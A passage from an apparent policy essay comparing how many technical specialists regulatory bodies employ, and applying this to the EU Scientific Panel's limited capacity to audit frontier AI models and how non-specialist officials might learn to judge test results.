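| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 40–60% |
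| Medical devices | 1,200 | 70–90% |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | 70–90% |

If we take the midpoint of each range, specialists average 70% of staff in the top three bodies and 50% in the other four. The difference is not large, and two of the less involved bodies have as high a proportion of specialists as the aircraft inspectors. One reason may be that the meaning of "specialist" depends on the field, so a body overseeing company auditors presumably counts accountants as specialists.

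Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry, and did not measure whether the bodies with more specialists did better work. Their figures also describe full-time staff rather than advisory panels that meet a few times a year. Still, agencies that have tested aircraft and medical devices for decades have had time to learn whom they need, and they have mostly hired people who understand the product.

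By one estimate, examining an AI model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. The EU's Scientific Panel plans to work in five areas, so examining one threat in each could take up to 60 people working full time. The panel has only 60 members, and all of them have other jobs. It therefore can't do the EU's testing itself, even if every member is a frontier specialist. It can decide which tests matter, notice when a company has run them badly, and explain the results to officials.

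For these jobs the panel needs enough specialists to recognise a bad test, and enough people from other fields who can follow the argument and say what a result would mean for a hospital or a bank. The non-specialists can learn the specialists' language, but not from a one-day briefing. Collins needed years of conversation to learn it, and Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. A government could shorten the process by having its policy advisers sit with a testing team for a few weeks whenever a major model comes out, and they would also learn which testers to believe.
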